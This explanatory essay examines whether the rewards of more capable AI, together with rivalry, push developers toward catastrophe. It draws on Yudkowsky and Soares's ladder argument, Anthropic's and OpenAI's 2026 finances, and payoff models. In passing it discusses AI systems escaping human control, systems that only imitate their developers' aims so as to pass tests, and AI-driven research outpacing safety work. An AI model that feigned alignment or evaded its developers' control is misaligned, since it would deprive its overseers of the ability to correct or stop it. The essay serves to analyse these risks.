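# Whether the rewards of better AI drive a race that ends in catastrophe

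## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose systems that write text and computer code, analyse images and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are called frontier developers because their systems are among the most capable yet built. When one of them has released a model clearly more capable than its previous best, it has tended to gain money, users and prestige, and those gains give it a reason to build another.

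Some researchers think this process will end in disaster. They argue that success at each step pays for the next, that competition keeps any single company from stopping, and that a developer will eventually build a system that humans cannot control. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The parts of their argument should be considered separately, because a reader can accept one and reject another.

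### The argument in steps

1. Each generation of AI systems brings visible gains to its developer and its customers.
2. Those gains give the developer both a motive to build the next generation and the means to do it.
3. Rivalry makes it costly for any developer to stop alone.
4. At some level of capability, which nobody can work out beforehand, a system can escape human control. The gains from weaker systems give no warning that the level is near.
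5. Developers will not have solved alignment by the time they reach that level.

Therefore the process ends in catastrophe.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), splits the task into three problems: working out what people want, getting a system to act on it consistently, and making sure the system really has those aims. The third is the hardest to check from outside, because a system that only imitates those aims can give the same answers in a test as one that has them.

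Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their interests. Aguirre uses the phrase more loosely, counting a chatbot's refusal to write a racist screed as a mild and arguably benign early case because the software does not do what its user asked. The narrower definition excludes such refusals, since the developer intended them and can train them away. Catastrophe means loss of control that does lasting harm to humanity, up to extinction.

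Developers are racing when they raise capability as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work, and pacing when they hold it back so that safety work can keep up.

### How developers train and sell a model

The core of a modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, or weights, that determine how the system turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how the weights are trained. They start out random, and the first outputs are useless. After each output, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts each of the billions of weights, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. This repeats billions of times, until the outputs are reliably good. Developers first train the model to predict huge collections of text and images, then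 train it further on feedback about how well it performs particular tasks.

Nobody writes by hand the abilities an AI model gains in training, and most of them can't be identified afterwards by inspecting its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training a model to growing a plant, because a gardener can supply water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. This matters for alignment because a developer who selects for good behaviour during training does not directly choose the aims that produce it.

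Training consumes compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on. Aguirre estimated that leading models in early 2025 required between 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to do that many. He also notes that extra training compute reliably improves a model's results on well-defined measures, although developers find it hard to predict which new abilities will appear. A company with more money can therefore buy more capability fairly directly, which is what "means" refers to in the second premise.

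The finished model usually stays on the developer's servers. Consumers pay a monthly subscription to use it, and businesses pay according to how much text it processes. Some developers also release the weights so that others can run the model themselves. Developers have to pay for training before customers pay to use the model, so they need either income from earlier models or investors who expect income from later ones, and a successful model helps them get both.

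Aguirre describes a loop in which impressive demonstrations and popular products attract investment, talent and competitors, and these produce better systems, which attract more of the same. He grants that many technologies have grown this way, but he thinks AI differs because AI systems now help to develop their successors. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, but he expects the effect in AI to be far more direct. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

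### Reward and rivalry

Two different incentives push a developer towards the next generation, and discussions of an "AI race" often run them together.

The reward incentive is what a developer would expect to gain from a more capable system even without rivals. Aguirre traces it to the price of labour. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and wages make up a substantial share of its costs. A system that could do employees' work, rather than just help them, could bring its owner trillions of dollars a year in revenue even if it captured only a fraction of those wages. He reasons that individuals will not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but employers will pay that much to replace a worker. He points to OpenAI's public definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable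 work". If he is right, a developer stands to gain much more from building a better model than from selling today's models more widely.

The rivalry incentive is what a developer expects to lose if a rival builds the more capable system first, since customers, investors and skilled staff may all move to the leader. Aguirre adds that participants also have a less commercial motive, because each believes it would be the best holder of the power that advanced AI confers and so does not want anyone else to hold it. He says governments feel this rivalry too, because their military and intelligence officials fear that the first country to build AGI could gain a permanent advantage.

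The reward incentive motivates developers to build better AI, and the rivalry incentive adds a reason to build it quickly. A developer with no competitors could spend two more years on safety and still collect most of the revenue from a better model, though the delay would lose it interest and test its investors' patience. A developer with close competitors cannot count on that revenue still being available after a delay. High profits are therefore not in themselves evidence of a race. A limit on speed that binds every developer at once would weaken the rivalry incentive but leave the reward incentive almost unchanged.

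A catastrophe would kill or disempower the people who run AI companies along with everyone else, but they might still risk it for three reasons. Some of them think the danger is small. A developer that takes the danger seriously may still expect a rival to go ahead regardless, so its own restraint would do little to prevent a catastrophe. And even a developer that correctly weighs its own survival ignores most of the harm, because nearly all of it would fall on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

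### The ladder in the dark

Near the end of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the whole argument with an image, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes. Competing AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung except the top one pays five times as much as the rung below: $10 billion, then $50 billion, $250 billion and $1.25 trillion. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone.

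The dollar figures are an illustration, not a forecast, but it matters that each rung pays five times as much as the last. The first three rungs pay $310 billion in total, and the fourth pays four times that. A company that stops partway therefore gives up more than it has earned so far, and the amount it gives up grows as it climbs. The image also includes both incentives. A fivefold payment would tempt a climber with no rivals, and Yudkowsky and Soares add rivalry when they write that the next rung may bring riches "to whoever takes it first".

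They claim that people who keep climbing for as long as they are unsure whether the next rung is fatal will eventually reach the one that is. They do not claim to know that it is the next one. If each new rung has a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, an invented figure, then anyone who climbs seven rungs has a better than even chance of setting off the explosion, even though each single step was likely to end well.

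This result depends on the risk staying the same at every step. If developers instead learned enough from each generation to make the next step half as dangerous as the one before, the total risk would never reach 20 percent, however many steps they took. The ladder therefore leads to near-certain disaster only if safety fails to improve quickly enough. The image itself gives no reason to expect that failure, so the argument relies on its premises about warning signs and alignment to provide one.

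Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "Before" and an "After", in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of alignment researcher Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In the Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the After, it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods safely only in the Before, but the methods have to work in the After. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not support the ladder picture, and he expects increasingly large failures long before a fatal one.

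### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky had used a similar image in 2023. In the *Full Transcript* of his interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, he asks listeners to imagine nuclear weapons that people could make out of laundry detergent. The weapons produce gold until they reach a certain size, then ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate what that size is. The idea of igniting the atmosphere comes from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air. They did the calculation, found the danger extremely unlikely, and went ahead, but Yudkowsky thinks no such calculation exists for AI.

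One of the hosts took Yudkowsky to mean that the danger rises as more people use ChatGPT. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people can run a finished model any number of times without harm and that the risk comes from laboratories building larger ones. On this view, sales of an existing model add to the danger only by helping to pay for the next one. In one of the routes to disaster that Yudkowsky sketches, a laboratory receives a giant investment and spends ten times as much on chips as before. Much of the money could be wasted, since 1 percent of $10 billion is still enough to accomplish something.

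He also explains why it matters that the threshold is unknown. If scientists could calculate the fatal quantity of detergent and agreed on it, governments might manage to keep everyone below it, even though smaller quantities still yielded gold. Without a known threshold, governments have no definite limit to agree on. Yudkowsky made the same point to a general audience in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, saying that the companies "rushing headlong to scale AI" will at some point produce something smarter than humanity, and that nobody knows how to calculate when.

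The emphasis on rivalry is older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with an incentive to finish first by skimping on safety precautions. According to its abstract, the factors that can raise the danger include additional teams and greater enmity between them. Unlike that model, which has a single prize at the finish line, the ladder has a prize on every rung, so success along the way can finance the rest of the climb. Aguirre's essay, which appeared six months before the book, gives the fullest account of that financing, describing a loop from product success to investment and back.

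MIRI has its own history of pessimism about alignment. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes a post by one of the institute's co-founders on 1 April 2022. The post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

### Claims about economics and claims about AI systems

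The premises about gains, motive and means, and rivalry are economic claims, so company accounts, models of competition and the past conduct of firms bear on them. The premises about an unknown threshold and unready alignment are claims about AI systems, and a company's revenue is not evidence for or against them.

Either group could hold while the other fails. Suppose AI companies are racing, with revenue from each generation of AI funding the next, but control turns out to be a manageable engineering problem, or failures come early and are small enough to learn from. The industry would then move fast, and perhaps be wasteful and accident-prone, but it would not cause the catastrophe. Now suppose the threshold is real and nobody can align a system beyond it, but customers lose interest, investors withdraw, or the companies agree to slow down. Developers might then stop before reaching the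 threshold. Weak profits would not guarantee safety, however, because a government that wanted AGI for military reasons could fund its development without any customers.

The two groups affect each other on one question, whether alignment will be ready in time. That depends on how hard the problem is, which is a fact about AI systems, and on how much time and money developers give it. Rivalry leaves less time for alignment, but revenue can provide more money for it if developers choose to spend it that way.

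The argument also depends on two assumptions that the five premises do not state. The first is that loss of control leads to lasting harm. Transformer's reviewer, who shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, finds that they never satisfactorily explain why a superintelligence with strange goals would necessarily exterminate people. The second is that nobody stops all the developers together. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but a common rule would spread the losses among them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best chips, and Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI systems. All three describe catastrophe as the result of letting the process run, and think that governments could still interrupt it.

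## Financial records: does each generation pay for the next?

According to the first two premises of the argument, a better model earns more revenue, revenue attracts investment, investment buys compute, and compute produces a better model. For years outsiders could follow this process only through leaks and company announcements. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed its accounts for the first time by filing a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has also filed one, but confidentially.

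### Revenue since 2024

Some of the available figures have been checked more thoroughly than others. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. That figure falls under the full-year accounts that an auditor must examine before a company can list. Quarterly results do not need a full audit, so Anthropic's figures for 2026 are its own statements, though it is legally liable for errors in a prospectus. OpenAI's finance chief has announced some totals on the record. OpenAI's other known figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources.

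Both companies prefer to cite annualized revenue, or run rate, which scales up a recent short period to a full year. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, which is usage fees over the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. In a fast-growing company, the result is much higher than sales over the previous twelve months. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, but its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion.

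OpenAI's revenue totals for 2024 and 2025 come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as reported in Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. LeMagIT's *OpenAI lève finalement 122 milliards de dollars* (2026) gives the monthly revenue that OpenAI announced when it raised money in early 2026. Anthropic's early figures appear in Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, in Big Technology's profile of its chief executive, *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). Its later figures come from the investment firm InterCapital (2026), Fortune (2026) and Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

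| Date | OpenAI, annualized | Anthropic, annualized | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $6 billion | about $1 billion | OpenAI: named executive. Anthropic: press |
| July 2025 | – | nearly $4.5 billion | Press |
| October 2025 | – | about $7 billion | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion | OpenAI: named executive. Anthropic: investment firm |
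| Spring 2026 | about $24 billion | about $30 billion | OpenAI: company statement. Anthropic: investment firm |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion | Press |
| End of July 2026 | – | $65 billion | Press |
| September 2026 | close to $50 billion | about $68 billion (third quarter times four) | OpenAI: investor documents. Anthropic: unaudited filing |

In October 2025, Anthropic's targets for its annualized revenue in 2026 ranged from $20 billion to $26 billion. It had passed them by spring 2026.

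Caution is needed with the last row. In late September 2026 the press put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion, which the Financial Times later corrected to about $50 billion. Business Today reports that investors got the higher number by adding 70 percent growth to a $40 billion base from August. In Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), an unnamed person says instead that the higher number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. If that person is right, the two companies were about level in September on a like-for-like basis, and much of Anthropic's apparent lead comes from differences in how the companies count revenue.

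### From a better model to more revenue

Models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive.

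The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how quickly customers move to new models, but not how much more they spend because of them. A developer that replaces its models every few months will earn nearly all its revenue from recent models even if its total sales are flat.

A better test is what happens when a developer's models fall behind, as seems to have happened to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Its revenue grew by more than 140 percent between the first and second quarters, then by 47 percent between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on model quality, because users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Over the same months OpenAI's revenue rose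 by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The article credits new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents that automate customers' work.

This only loosely fits the claim that quality drives revenue. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so it can explain little of the results for a quarter that started in July. The two companies also grew at almost the same rate that quarter, although OpenAI had momentum and Anthropic had supposedly lost it. Falling behind may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but its sales still rose by more than $5 billion in three months.

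### From revenue to compute

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million to provide free access to Claude. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is about $2.50 for work that includes building the next models for every dollar spent on serving paying customers.

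Customers paid for most of this. After the cost of serving them, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. OnlyCFO objects that this margin makes the business look better than it is, because accountants treat the cost of developing a model as research even though the model will need replacing within months. If an arbitrary half of Anthropic's research spending counted as a cost of sales, the margin would fall to about 55 percent.

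Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Higher compute spending explains the change. Spending for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, to about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than Anthropic had spent in the previous six months. Revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and these figures imply that it then fell to about $1.70. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had set the schedule for the new chips long before it knew how much it would sell that summer.

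Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, about $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Investors had made loans to the company that they could convert into shares. Those loans became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

Cash is a clearer measure. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, according to the figures that thezvi quotes. That means it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than customers paid it over five years. Investors funded its 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion, on sales of $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in more cash than it spent on running them and buying equipment.

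PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Revenue therefore covered less than half of its spending, though that was an improvement on the quarter before. Investors still pay for the rest, whereas in 2026 one generation of Anthropic's models has come close to paying for the next.

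### Spending on sales that do not exist yet

Even Anthropic's revenue does not cover what it has promised to buy. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, notes that nearly $450 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, which works out to more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, but most of the large ones bind it whether or not it uses the capacity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the money.

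OpenAI has made a similar bet with less income behind it. In February 2026 it told investors that it expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 and planned to spend about $600 billion by then, according to an unnamed person in Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026). An older forecast, in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), put OpenAI's 2028 operating loss at $74 billion, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue. OpenAI would need outside money to cover a loss of that size. It raised $122 billion in early 2026 and was seeking more by autumn.

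Investors put up this money to pay for systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic tells them that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Capturing one percent of that would bring in $400 billion a year, and an investment can make sense even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose that $100 billion of spending has a one-in-ten chance of creating a company worth $2 trillion. The expected value is $200 billion, twice the amount spent, even though investors lose their money nine times out of ten. The odds are invented, but the reasoning explains how a developer can lose money on every generation and still finance the next one. It also explains why Aguirre emphasizes replacing workers so heavily, since only a market of that size justifies the spending.

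In a letter at the front of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders acknowledge that their investments may seem "irresponsibly large at first glance". Steve Inskeep quotes the letter in WXXI News' *Anthropic is preparing to go public* (2026), where his guest, the journalist Casey Newton, explains that a developer must order data centres years before it knows what demand will be.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest stock market debut on record according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At the close the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that other holders have a right to receive. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total raised to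 more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It plans to spend the money on data centres, staff and training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming* (2026).

At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, so they were clearly paying for more than those sales. But they still took sales into account. Before the listing, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing new financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Investors who expect future gains can fund a developer through years of losses, but each quarter's revenue changes what they expect.

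Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers in the private placement as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All make or rent out computing hardware, so part of what they invest will come back to them as sales. Such arrangements make the chain look stronger than it is, because the same money can appear first as investment in a developer and then as AI revenue for its supplier.

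### The large technology companies

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres. The Financial Times put their combined capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, at $410 billion in 2025. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that by April 2026 they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year. By October the figure was about $750 billion. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

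Much of this money comes from advertising, online shopping and office software, businesses that predate chatbots. More and more of it comes from debt. These four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of high-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. AI also brings in some revenue. Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). But some of their cloud customers are AI developers, who pay partly with investors' money.

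Meta comes closest to spending on expected returns alone. It sells no cloud services and its AI app had been slow to catch on, yet in April it raised its spending plan to as much as $145 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that he did not have "a very precise plan" for developing each product. Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester, said companies make such bets because the payoff from leading in AI appears to be high.

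Investors have begun to object. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October, after it kept its spending plan despite slowing search advertising. A company with large profits from other products can ignore such a reaction for longer than OpenAI can.

### Whether being ahead pays

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. The top place on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. If the reward went only to the best model, the lead should be worth defending and harder to take than this record suggests.

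Rivals catch up in several ways, including by paying the leader for answers they can use to train their own models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and OnlyCFO attributes most of that revenue to other companies training their models on Claude's answers. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article cites figures from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent in less than two years.

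Companies with one of the best models can still earn a lot. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers will evidently pay many times more for work they want done well. Newton links Anthropic's high margins to its having "arguably had the best model for most of the past year or two", but warns that its competitors keep improving.

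So far, this record counts against the idea of a single winner. A developer that loses first place can regain it with its next release, and its sales keep growing in the meantime. But it can't stop releasing models. If four-fifths of a company's revenue comes from models under six months old, a year without a new one would expose most of its sales to rivals. The changes in the lead therefore weaken the version of the race argument in which developers compete to win once and for all, but support the version in which they must keep releasing models to protect the revenue they already have.

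Past turnover among leading developers is weak evidence about what would happen if a lead compounded. If AI systems took over AI research, a developer seven weeks ahead might use that time to extend its lead. thezvi reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, which he calls "closing the loop", and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

### AI systems that help build their successors

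The link discussed so far between one generation of models and the next is financial. A developer can also link them directly, by using its current model to help develop the next one.

Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. That month, it also said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

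Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this loop is not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, each generation would speed up research enough to produce the next at least as quickly, without more people or chips. A high share of AI-written code does not show that this is happening. If writing code takes half a researcher's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, research goes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The speed of research is then limited by the time needed to choose what to try, run experiments and interpret the results, and experiments need chips that better code does not supply.

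Anthropic's accounts show that its headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, and that its compute spending grew even faster. A company whose models could improve themselves on their own would have less reason to nearly triple its staff. But Anthropic was also preparing to serve many more customers, so one cannot tell from its hiring how much Claude contributed to research.

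Even an incomplete loop matters to the argument, because it could shorten the time available for alignment. Anthropic warns investors that AI-accelerated research may improve its models faster than it can develop and test safety measures. In one sample week in July 2026, it used 6 percent of its research compute for safety. Within the portion of that research compute directed by AI systems, the safety share was 12 percent.

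### What customers have gained

The evidence is thinner for the first premise's claim that customers gain too. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed flat at 37 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo Global Management, as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". That is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 37 percent, unless the reported effects are very small or occurred mostly at technology companies.

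Claude sells best in software, but even there the gains shrink before they reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Cabot Wealth also sees limits in the customer stories that Anthropic chose for its prospectus, where the results are impressive in software and the life sciences but weak elsewhere.

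Customers nevertheless keep buying more. Anthropic's existing business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier, although a few very large accounts can raise such an average. Customers may see benefits that company earnings do not yet reflect, since firms often need years to reorganize around a new technology. They may also be experimenting, or afraid of being left behind. Their reasons matter because about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from pay-as-you-go use, which a disappointed customer can stop at once, while Anthropic's contracts for compute run for years.

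### Capability, revenue and cause

Capability and revenue have risen together since 2024, but so have many other things, most importantly compute. OpenAI's computing capacity slightly more than tripled, from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue grew by almost the same factor. Friar presented the two as closely linked. More chips let a developer train a better model, but they also let it serve more customers with the model it already has. Anthropic says that demand for Claude has consistently exceeded the compute available, so extra capacity would probably have produced some of its growth even if its models had not improved.

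Price cuts, new products such as the coding tool Claude Code, and resale through cloud companies all raised sales over the same period. Separating their effects from the effect of more capable models would require comparing similar customers who received a better model at different times, at the same price. Developers could run that comparison, but none of the published accounts contains one.

Even a clean estimate of how much a more capable model raised revenue would not separate the reward incentive from the rivalry incentive. Some of the increase would come from work that nobody had used AI for before (the reward incentive) and some from customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor (the rivalry incentive), but Anthropic and OpenAI report only the total.

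## Models in which rivals build despite a shared danger

Unlike company accounts, a mathematical model can separate the effect of reward from that of rivalry, because its author sets every payoff and can remove the rival. Such a model can show who would build AI at a given level of danger and which facts that choice depends on, but it does not measure how dangerous AI is.

### One developer with no rival

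In a simplified version of the ladder that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a single developer climbs, and each successful step multiplies its money by five. With probability p, a step instead ends in a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing. On average, a step multiplies its money by 5(1 − p). A developer that cares only about its expected money continues whenever 5(1 − p) exceeds 1, that is, when p is below 80 percent.

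Suppose p is 10 percent. Each step then multiplies expected money by 4.5, so after five steps it has grown about 1,845-fold. The developer has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of surviving all five steps with 3,125 times its original money, and a 41 percent chance of ruin. Under its rule the developer never stops, so if p stays at 10 percent, eventual ruin is almost certain.

Most people don't value money like this, since a second fortune matters less to them than the first. A developer that values money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, would continue for p below 55 percent. This developer is more cautious, but would still take every step when p is 10 percent.

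Counting other people's losses makes far more difference. If the developer has M dollars and a disaster would do L dollars of harm to others, the next step is worth taking only when M(4 − 5p) is greater than pL. At p = 10 percent, the harm must be less than 35 times the money the developer already has. The real ratio would be much larger. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, the deaths of about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A developer with $10 billion that counted this loss would continue only if the chance of disaster were below about one in 85,000. With $250 billion it would accept about one in 3,400, because a fivefold gain is then worth more while the possible harm is unchanged.

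So even without a rival, a developer can keep building better AI until it ruins itself, if it ignores the harm to others and the danger does not fall. Making the developer bear the cost of that harm would stop it, but this remedy is less reliable when there is a rival.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to build the next system or hold. If both hold, each gets 10. If only one builds, it gets 20 and the other gets 3. If both build, each gets 12. Each builder adds an independent chance h of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The numbers are invented. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for h = 10 percent.

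| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 10 | 3(1 − h) = 2.7 |
| Developer builds | 20(1 − h) = 18 | 12(1 − h)² = 9.72 |

At h = 10 percent, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building yields 18 rather than 10 if the rival holds, and 9.72 rather than 2.7 if the rival builds. Both therefore build, and each ends up with 9.72 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had held. Together they run a 19 percent chance of disaster.

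Much of what a builder gains comes at its rival's expense. Leaving the disaster aside, the two earn 20 in total if both hold, 23 if one builds and 24 if both build. A lone builder gains 10, but its rival loses 7. Each builder also endangers its rival, and Gan (2026) calls this effect the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Raising h changes the outcome, and two comparisons determine where. If the rival holds, building is better as long as 20(1 − h) is greater than 10, so for h below 50 percent. If the rival builds, building is better as long as 12(1 − h)² is greater than 3(1 − h). One factor of (1 − h) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves 12(1 − h) greater than 3, so h must be below 75 percent. This gives three ranges:

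- Below 50 percent, each developer builds whatever it expects of the other.
- From 50 to 75 percent, each does best by copying the other, so either both build or both hold.
- Above 75 percent, each holds whatever it expects of the other.

The danger from the rival's system is the factor that cancels. If the rival builds, its system threatens the developer whether or not the developer builds too, so the developer weighs only the extra danger from its own system. Deterring a developer therefore takes a higher h when its rival is building than when its rival is holding.

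In the middle range, a developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold. At h = 60 percent, if the rival holds, the developer gets 10 by holding and 8 by building. If the rival builds, the developer gets 1.2 by holding and 1.92 by building. It should therefore hold if it thinks the rival is at least 27 percent likely to hold. At h = 51 percent, that threshold rises to 88 percent.

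These ranges help with a dispute about what kind of game the AI race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the middle range here, where each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. This is sensible because, in the two-developer example, the same prizes produce different games at different levels of danger.

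The example is not a prisoner's dilemma when h is below 8.7 percent either, because both developers then do better if both build than if both hold. Two self-interested developers would refuse a common rule against building until their combined chance of disaster reached one in six. People outside the companies, who would share in the disaster but not in the payoffs, might want the rule at a much lower risk.

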